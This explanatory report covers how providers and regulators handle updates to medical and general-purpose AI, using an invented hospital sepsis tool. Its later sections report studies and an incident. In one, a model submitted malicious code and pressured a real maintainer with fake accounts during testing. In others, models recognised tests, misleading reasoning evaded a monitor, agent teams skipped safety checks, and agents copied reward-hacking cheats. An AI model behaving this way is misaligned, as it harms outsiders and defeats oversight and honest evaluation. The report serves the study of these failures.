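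The A/B test was a limited release, and it worked as intended, but it measured whether people liked the new version. A hospital could easily measure preference in the same way. If it asked nurses which version of the sepsis tool they preferred, many would choose the one with fewer alerts, and the survey wouldn't include the patients that version missed.

### When the supplier makes the change

A provider that builds on another company's model may have no say in when it changes. Xu and Wu note that suppliers retire old models on a published schedule, and that customers must move to a newer one or lose access. Performance can also change abruptly, as in a study cited by Cacioli in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

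Suppose the sepsis tool uses a supplier's language model to turn nurses' notes into a list of symptoms. The software is written to read "fever: yes", but the new version of the model writes "The patient has a fever". A person would understand both the same way, but the software finds no entry and records no fever. Xu and Wu measured this kind of effect between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. The update therefore made the model worse for programs that need an exact format, but hardly affected people reading the answers.

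The provider can best protect itself by building a regression test from its own tasks. It should run each task several times, because in Xu and Wu's data, one run of each version exposed only 87 of 202 reliable regressions, along with 88 apparent regressions that repeated runs didn't confirm. Fifty runs may be too expensive, but Cacioli found that three were enough for fairly reliable results with the small models.

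The provider can also ask for a fixed, dated version of the model, advance notice of its retirement, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. The software can reject answers in the wrong format and warn staff that it couldn't read the notes, which is better than recording no symptoms. But after the date when the supplier switches off the old model, the provider can't go back to it and needs a version of the tool that works without the notes. The provider should test that version before that date.

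The hospital may not know that the tool contains a supplier's model, so its contract should require the provider to name such components and to report changes before they reach the wards. The hospital can also keep a small set of its own past cases and run them through the tool after every update, including updates the provider describes as minor. If the tool no longer flags patients it used to flag, the hospital can return to timed checks while the provider finds out why.

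## When a changed model needs a new assessment or approval

When a regulator approves an AI system, the evidence it reviews covers only one version. If the provider can then change the model freely, hospitals may soon be using a product that nobody outside the company has examined. But if every change needs a new review, patients have to wait for improvements and repairs.

Suppose twenty hospitals like the invented one use the sepsis tool and together admit 200,000 patients a year. A good update lowers the number of serious harms from 10 to 8 in 10,000 admissions, so delaying it for a six-month review leads to 20 serious harms that it would have prevented. A bad update raises the number from 10 to 16 and causes 30 additional serious harms in the three months the provider takes to notice. Even if reviewers caught every bad update, reviewing every update would prevent more harm than it caused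 only if more than 40% were bad. If a review took one month, that threshold would drop to 10%.

Regulators can avoid some of this delay by approving certain changes in advance.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law exempts changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain three parts, as does the edition reissued in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA officials stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional.

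The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. It also states how often updates will come, whether software makes them automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. An entry for the sepsis tool might read:

> Once a year, the provider retrains the model on new records from hospitals that already use it. The new version must raise fewer false alarms than the original, and its sensitivity can be at most two percentage points lower.

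The modification protocol explains how, for each change, the manufacturer will collect training and test data and keep them separate, retrain the model, test its performance against stated acceptance criteria, and release the update. The FDA expects these tests to compare the updated device with both the original device and the last modified version, which helps prevent small losses in performance from adding up over many updates.

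The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all the changes. For example, annual retraining and a lower alert threshold might each add a tolerable number of false alarms to the sepsis tool, but together they might produce more alerts than nurses can answer.

Retraining on the same kind of data from the same population is the most obvious change to include in a plan. The FDA also mentions new sources of an existing input, such as another make of scanner, and better performance for a subgroup that the device already covers. A plan can't change the device's intended use. It also generally shouldn't change the indications for use, which include the condition and the patients the device is for, because the FDA finds it hard to judge such changes before they are made. Some changes may be unsuitable for any device's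 plan.

The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change. For a continuously learning sepsis tool, the provider would have to specify those boundaries before knowing what the model would learn.

Manufacturers should tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should not describe changes the manufacturer hasn't made yet, since a nurse might rely on an improvement the device doesn't have. The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, although manufacturers can leave out trade secrets.

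### When a change fails or doesn't fit the plan

If a new version does not meet its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA allows another test if the manufacturer finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This makes sense if, for example, the test server crashed. But a company that wants to release an update can often find something wrong with a test it has failed, and every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

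The manufacturer also has to follow the protocol exactly. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard to determine the correct answers, so it needs a new submission. A significant departure from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

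Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. Another of the FDA's examples is a patient monitor that detects when someone becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the manufacturer discovers that the model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs to make a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and nobody has examined the risks of that use.

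If the change fits the plan and passes its tests, the FDA doesn't review the modified device again. It relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and keep the records. The manufacturer must also follow the FDA's quality system rules, and the agency may refuse a plan from a manufacturer that has seriously violated them.

### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had plans. Of the 28, 15 were in radiology, 4 in neurology and 3 in anaesthesiology. The manufacturers of the other 140 devices may not have intended to update them, or may have found it easier to get the first version authorised without a plan. The count doesn't show which changes the plans allow or how often manufacturers have used them.

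Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an example of software updated under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. This subgroup test matters because performance can improve on average while new errors make it worse for some patients.

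### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For most medical AI, the assessment involves an independent organisation called a notified body, while providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, do it alone.

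Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will keep using it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats such a system as new, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the first conformity assessment. Read literally, this exemption covers only continuous learning, and planned retraining is a separate release. But planned retraining can probably avoid a new assessment too, because the definition of substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

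CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, illustrates how unclear the boundary is. It describes a retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also used it to decide on promotions and to analyse videos of candidates, the change would probably be substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer:

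- uses the system for all its vacancies
- retrains it every year on recent applications, which slightly shifts its performance between groups
- lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides
- receives an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying language model

In each case, the first assessment determines which changes count as planned. A provider can do more work at the start to cover many changes, or assess a narrow product and do more reassessment later.

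In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and none seem to have appeared by early December. CERRE suggests that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. It also points out that, under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. For instance, a provider that changes how the sepsis tool reads nurses' notes might not have to test the encryption again.

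A harder case arises when AI systems use each other's outputs. In another of CERRE's examples, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates its model under an approved plan, and the estimates improve. But the scores now mean something slightly different from those the ward system was tested with, so it may miss patients even though nobody has changed it. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification. The hospital is probably best placed to notice the problem, but only if somebody tells it about the update.

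European medical device law has its own test, under which an update can count as a "significant change" and need a new assessment. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, report that the costs often lead manufacturers to keep their models fixed after release. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to device law. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026.

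### When the hospital becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that did any of these would have to meet the provider's obligations, including the conformity assessment.

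This could surprise a hospital that thinks it has only adjusted a setting. The original provider generally has to supply information and reasonable technical access, but CERRE notes that the Act doesn't seem to require the hospital to tell the provider about the change. The provider might therefore keep sending updates that it has tested only with the original settings. Their contract should require each side to report its changes to the other.

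Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the developer of a general-purpose model can also change a medical product's behaviour by retraining the model, without any action by the hospital. They warn that a medical provider may have no contractual way to get the documentation it needs from a model developer, especially one outside the EU, and advise making that documentation a condition of purchase.

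### Modified general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify how large the modification has to be. The Commission tried to settle this in its July 2025 guidelines with an indicative threshold, under which a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

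Modifiers often don't know how much computation it took to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes substitute thresholds measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations computers perform in training. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for the most powerful models and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

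Few companies will reach either figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the provider of the sepsis tool trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 10 million tokens of nurses' notes, it would use about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower limit is roughly 70,000 times higher. The company would still be the provider of the sepsis tool, and a change to the language model could be a substantial modification of that tool.

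Computing power is easy to measure, but it's a crude guide to how much a model has changed. A little extra training can have a large effect on behaviour, for example if someone trains a model to ignore its safety instructions. But a stricter rule would affect thousands of small companies that make harmless adjustments. A modifier that crosses the limit is responsible only for its modification. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the modifier can add details of its new data and methods to the original developer's documentation.

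Developers of the most powerful models can also sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which requires a report on each model's risks and the reasons for accepting them. Signatories must update the report if something materially undermines those reasons, such as further training that changes what the model can do, access to new tools, or a serious incident. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For models without one intended purpose, this test seems more useful than comparing computing power, though it depends heavily on the developer's judgement.

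### US banks work without prior approval

Under their general guidance on model risk, US bank regulators don't approve models before banks use them. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The bank first judges how material a model is, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. A model that sets interest rates on a large loan portfolio needs rigorous validation, while a minor one may need only an entry in the bank's records and some monitoring. Validation includes checking the design and comparing predictions with outcomes. People with enough expertise and independence should challenge the developers, and they need enough influence to get the model changed.

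Validation usually comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validating it if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. After a change, the bank decides how much of the validation to repeat. If it wants to use the model for something new, it should analyse that use and review its controls. Ignoring these recommendations won't by itself bring supervisory criticism, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

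This flexibility makes more sense for banks than for hospitals. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank that uses a bad model often loses its own money. If the sepsis tool misses a case, the patient bears most of the harm. But a bank's model that wrongly refuses loans can also hurt customers without costing the bank much.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management, so they have less specific guidance for these models than for others, even though these models change most often. It is reasonable to avoid detailed rules that would soon be out of date, but much of SR 26-2 consists of broad principles, such as independent challenge and monitoring, that would apply to a language model too.

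| | FDA, medical devices | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US banks, SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before first use | FDA review, for devices that need it | Conformity assessment by a notified body or the provider | Usually the bank's own validation |
| Planned change | No new submission if it follows an authorised plan | No new assessment if the first one covered it | The bank decides how much to validate |
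| Unplanned change | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The bank decides how much to validate |
| Generative AI | No general exclusion from change control plans | Included, with separate rules for general-purpose models | Excluded |

### Three changes to the sepsis tool

Suppose the provider of the invented tool wants to retrain the model on new records from the same hospitals, offer the tool for children, and lower the alert threshold. The table shows whether each change would likely need a new assessment or approval under the FDA's rules and the AI Act.

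| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on records from the same hospitals | No new submission if an authorised plan covers it and the new version passes | No new assessment if the first one covered it; otherwise it depends on the effect on compliance |
| Extension to children | New submission | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes |
| Lower alert threshold | Could probably go into a plan; otherwise depends on the effect on safety or effectiveness | Unclear unless the first assessment covered the new setting |

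Retraining is the easiest case, but a weak plan could still allow a harmful version. The retrained version described earlier had better sensitivity but may have caused slightly more serious harm. It could meet a plan's limits if they covered only overall sensitivity and specificity. The provider should therefore add limits on negative flips and on performance for each patient group.

Extending the tool to children effectively makes it a new product. A healthy toddler's pulse would be alarmingly fast in an adult, so a model trained on adults could raise alerts for many healthy children. The provider would need new training data, a new list of hazards and tests on children's wards. Under the AI Act, a hospital that made this change on its own would probably become the provider.

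If the original tool already covered children, a plan might remove the need for a new submission, but only if it named the change. In one of the FDA's examples, an ultrasound assistant is authorised for adults and children, and the manufacturer wants to claim better performance for some children. The manufacturer must file a new submission because its plan doesn't mention this improvement.

A change to the alert threshold is harder to classify because the model stays the same. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 80% to 90% and cuts specificity from 90% to 80%. Among 10,000 patients, the tool would then miss 50 sepsis cases instead of 100, but raise 1,900 false alarms instead of 950. Nurses would have 1,000 more alerts to answer, and only 19% of alerts would be correct. Whether patients would be safer depends on how many nurses are on the ward to answer them.

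Hospitals have good reasons to want different thresholds, since Epic's revised sepsis model needed very different ones in Michigan and Georgia to reach the same sensitivity. It is probably best for the provider to test a range of thresholds before the first assessment and let hospitals choose within it. A US plan could treat the choice of threshold as a local adaptation, in which case the FDA wants the manufacturer to specify the local conditions that justify a change. The software should block settings outside the range, so that a hospital can't accidentally make a change that needs a new assessment.

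### Can anyone foresee which changes will matter?

The main argument for approving changes in advance is speed. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that such plans reduce the need for repeated submissions and let manufacturers use data from real patients to improve their products. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without good plans, reviews could delay improvements to surgical AI.

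The safety argument for a plan seems at least as strong. Under a plan, the provider has to set its acceptance criteria before it has invested in a particular update, and the regulator can reject criteria that are too weak.

But a plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw. Freyer and colleagues argue that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative medical AI, and that plans don't suit models that learn continuously or agents that consult databases whose contents change. They add that US manufacturers' flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. A vague plan would allow more changes but give the regulator less to examine.

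This objection is weaker for routine maintenance. The provider of the sepsis tool may not know how patients will change over the next three years, but it can be fairly sure it will want to retrain the model on their records. It can't plan for a new disease that looks like sepsis. If one appears, a new review is appropriate, perhaps an urgent one, because the old tests may no longer measure the right thing.

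A more worrying problem is that nobody may foresee how a planned change will fail. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. If a regulator had approved that process in advance, the update would probably have passed. Similarly, the sepsis tool's protocol might require tests on every age group but not on patients who speak little English. The provider could then follow the protocol perfectly while the tool got worse for those patients.

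A plan should therefore let people stop a release for reasons that aren't in the protocol, such as a nurse's report that the new alerts come too late. It could also expire after a few updates or a couple of years, so that an outside reviewer has to look at the whole system again. CERRE suggests a similar periodic check for the EU, to see whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but cautions that this would raise compliance costs. For a tool that hundreds of hospitals use, the cost of an extra review every two years seems modest, particularly if the current version can stay in use during the review.

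## General-purpose models and agents

Most of the steps so far work because the sepsis tool does one job. Suppose the hospital also buys an assistant built on a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks. Staff use it to summarise notes, answer questions about drugs, draft discharge letters and order blood tests through the hospital's software. The provider can try to follow the same process, but will have difficulty with the first step.

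### Where the process loses its footing

The assistant has no single intended purpose. If it leaves an allergy out of a summary, probably nobody gets hurt when a manager uses the summary to plan beds, but the patient could die when a doctor uses it to prescribe penicillin. The provider can't estimate how serious the error is without knowing the use, and staff may find a new use every week.

The outputs are open-ended too. The sepsis tool either raises an alert or doesn't, so testers can classify every result as a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. A discharge letter can be correct in every sentence and still omit that the patient stopped taking a blood thinner. Two good doctors would also write different letters, so testers have no single right answer to compare with.

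No one can assemble a complete set of tests either. Just 30 yes-or-no facts in a patient's notes allow more than a billion combinations. The sepsis tool has this problem too, but a sample of the hospital's past patients is a reasonable guide to its future ones. There is no comparable sample of the questions staff will think to ask a general-purpose model next month.

An agent, which acts through other software, adds a further difficulty because its errors can build up. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task without an error only about 82% of the time. The real figure may be better because agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they can't undo some actions, such as sending a letter.

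### What ISO left out

ISO/TS 24971-2 does not cover language models or other generative AI. ISO 14971 itself still covers medical devices that use them, so manufacturers of these devices follow the same process with less guidance.

NSF, which called this exclusion leaky, adds that on a strict reading it contradicts the specification's own definition of machine learning. "Contradicts" may be a little strong, since a document can define a broad category and cover only part of it. But NSF also points out that ISO seems to have had in mind models with a limited range of inputs and outputs, definable right answers, and testable acceptance criteria. The sepsis tool roughly fits this description, but the assistant doesn't.

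The range of outputs might therefore be a more useful boundary. If a language model reads nurses' notes and can answer only "fever", "no fever" or "not recorded", the provider can count its errors as it would for any other classifier, and much of ISO's advice would apply. The provider needs a different approach if the same model writes the discharge letter.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

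Developers of the most capable models start with a short list of severe outcomes, such as a biological attack, because they can't list everything that hundreds of millions of people might do with the models. For each outcome, they set a capability threshold at the point where a model would make it much more likely. They then test for that capability and decide in advance which safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold. For example, a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon might need filters on its answers and much stronger protection against theft.

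Companies publish these rules in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. Early examples were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a document by December 2025. Besides thresholds and safeguards, the documents typically include commitments to pause under certain conditions.

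Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to something similar. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities and decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words.

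This approach has the advantage of not requiring a full list of uses. But a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk, because the probability of harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how well the safeguards stop them. The approach is also of limited help to the hospital, because a model far below every threshold for catastrophe can still leave out a patient's allergy.

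### What classical risk management would add

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that AI companies' policies lack basic parts of the risk management used in other dangerous industries. The policies they discuss had no well-defined risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk the company commits not to exceed. The policies also lacked systematic searches for risks and even rough numerical estimates of them. Without a fixed tolerance, a company can accept slightly more risk with each new model, much as a sepsis tool can get worse through a series of approved updates.

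Campos and colleagues mainly compare AI with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the risk tolerance for AI, through a democratic process, and that until they do, developers should at least state their own.

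The next step is to build a risk model, which breaks the route to harm into parts that someone can estimate. In an example with invented figures, 20 criminal groups a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause $500 million in damage, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. Under the developer's risk tolerance, its model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a successful attack.

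| Situation | Yearly chance of at least one successful attack | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 2.0% | None |
| The model raises every group's chance to 0.3% | 5.8% | 3.9 points |
| Safeguards keep 15 of the 20 groups from using it | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| Same safeguards, but the model raises the other 5 groups' chance to 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.9 points |

Fixing any two of the model's capability, the strength of the safeguards and the tolerance determines the third. In the third row, the developer just meets its tolerance. If the model becomes more capable, as in the fourth row, the developer has to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so developers may have to limit capabilities.

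The 0.3% is the weak point, because nobody can count such attacks the way testers count missed sepsis cases. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, for example by asking which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks would form a benchmark whose scores give some indication of risk. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They acknowledge that such links remain difficult to establish.

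The comparison with aviation is also a bit generous to AI, because aircraft engineers have failure rates for individual parts and decades of flights to learn from, while the catastrophes that AI developers worry about mostly haven't happened. Even so, a rough estimate seems better than none, because an outsider can challenge the 0.3% figure more easily than a company's statement that its safeguards are appropriate.

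Campos and colleagues also want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. The same reason applies to setting the sepsis tool's acceptance criteria before its test.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these thresholds depend on tests, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but detects 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. It would misbehave about 5 times in 1,000 tests, compared with about 50 times in 1,000 real tasks. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this tenfold error.

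An incident in July 2026 illustrates this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test. No real-world harm resulted. AISI's security team discovered the incident when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

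Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that protect Anthropic's generally available models. An OpenAI model also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, and Scientific American quotes the company as saying that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is fair, but many companies now give agents internet access for ordinary work.

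In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation. They restarted the model just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When they asked the model directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task with all 16 pieces of evidence, it attacked every time. When they also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

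A provider therefore can't establish how an agent will behave by asking it questions. The hospital's assistant might correctly explain that only a doctor can approve a certain test, and then order the test without that approval halfway through a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Another later Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its behaviour in 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did this far more often. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the later models' lower attack rates came from better values or from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious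 Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed the victims were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated. Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight. In separate tests, UK AISI found that two Anthropic models didn't spontaneously sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

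Monitoring during use partly avoids this problem because the tasks are real. But a bad justification can mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. AISI has concluded that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. For the same reason, design controls take priority over warnings for the sepsis tool.

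### Why a team of agents may check less

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running the same model. One task in the study was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis.

The agents received 400 synthetic patient records to build the program, and the researchers tested it on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases. The business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, where treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, while a $1,000 average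 allows treating only 14.

The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a manager agent divided the job among eight programmer agents. They ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task does not reliably predict a small gap on another.

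Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Each programmer agent kept to its own part of the work. Teams tested the finished program less often and noticed harm less often, and when they did notice harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. To measure this effect, the researchers compared each arrangement with the basic team, then repeated the comparison after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

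| Arrangement | Sensitivity compared with the basic team | After accounting for testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 points | +3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 points | +6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 points | +14.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +31.8 points | +12.0 points |

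The safety lead was one programmer agent responsible for the whole program and permitted to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out requirements for the whole system. The document did not make agents check more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

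The explanation is plausible but not certain. Another language model read the transcripts to identify which agents had tested what, and it had access to each program's results, which could have influenced its answers. The same behaviours explained the gap much less well on the news task. The study also used only Anthropic's models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital with few beds might not want to treat so many people.

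### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also learn bad habits from each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

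| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. A check can therefore catch nearly every violation without preventing other agents from copying the ones they see.

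Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But the cheat was also a way to pass an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why many agents copied it even after a rejection. A warning from an honest agent helped most if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already labelled as accepted.

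In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this difference may be because some problems were easier to cheat on, which would affect neighbours in the same way. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

The results depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so it would be unwise to rank companies on this result. All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start in normal use.

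Assessing each model alone doesn't establish that a group of them is safe. Suppose one agent in a hospital catches half of all errors in discharge letters. If three such agents checked every letter independently, they would miss only 12.5% of errors. But if each one left most of the checking to the others and caught only 10%, together they would miss 73%, compared with 50% for one agent working alone.

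### What a deployer can still do

The hypothetical hospital can't retrain the model behind its assistant or inspect most of the developer's tests, but it controls where it uses the assistant and what it allows the assistant to do.

Narrowing the assistant's use is the most effective way to restore the ordinary risk management process. The hospital could replace the open chat window with a button that drafts a discharge letter from a fixed set of fields. It would then know who uses the output and which omissions are dangerous, and it could test the assistant on a few hundred old letters. Some staff will miss the chat window and may use a public chatbot instead, so the hospital should ask what they use the window for before removing it.

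Limiting permissions matters most for agents. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 tasks a month and makes a dangerous change to a prescription in one task in 1,000. If it can change prescriptions itself, it makes 10 dangerous changes a month. If it can only suggest changes and a pharmacist catches 80% of the bad ones, 2 get through. If it has no access to prescriptions, none get through. The hospital should enforce the limit in the prescribing software, because Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a written instruction. A pharmacist who has to approve 300 suggestions a day may stop reading them.

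The hospital should test the whole system, with the same tools, shared records and number of agents it will have on the wards. One useful test is to set a task that the agents can't complete within the rules, as Vaid did, and see whether they report this or find a way around it. Another is to compare the team with a single agent, which may be safer as well as cheaper. The test environment should contain no real patients and no route to outside systems.

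If the hospital does use a team, it can give one agent responsibility and authority for the final result, as Srinivasan and colleagues did, and make a named person responsible for that agent. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected work from the shared record may help too, but Vaid didn't test this.

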